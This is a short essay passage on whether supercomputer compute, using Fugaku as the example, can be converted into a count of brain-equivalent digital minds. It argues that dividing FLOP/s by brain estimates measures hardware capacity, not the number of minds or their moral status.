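Proposals to count digital minds (minds that run on computers) in brain-equivalents depend much more directly on the conversion. The obvious way is to divide a computer's FLOP/s by a brain's. For Fugaku, this gives 40,000 brains at 10¹³ FLOP/s each, 400 at 10¹⁵, 4 at 10¹⁷, and less than a thousandth of one at 10²¹. Rapid growth in computing power does not shrink this uncertainty, because a tenfold higher estimate for the brain always makes the count ten times smaller.

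Dividing a computer's FLOP/s by the brain figure doesn't give the number of minds it is running, even if the brain figure is treated as an upper bound. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for one brain's abilities, Fugaku could support at least 400 such systems, provided that it had enough memory and the software existed, but this describes only what the hardware could run. The same FLOP/s could also run one system at ten times human speed or ten systems at human speed.

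Carlsmith explicitly leaves consciousness and moral status out of his definition of task performance, so showing that a machine meets his standard would not settle whether it has either. Someone can count the running copies of a program without converting compute into brain equivalents, but would need a separate reason to count each copy as a mind.
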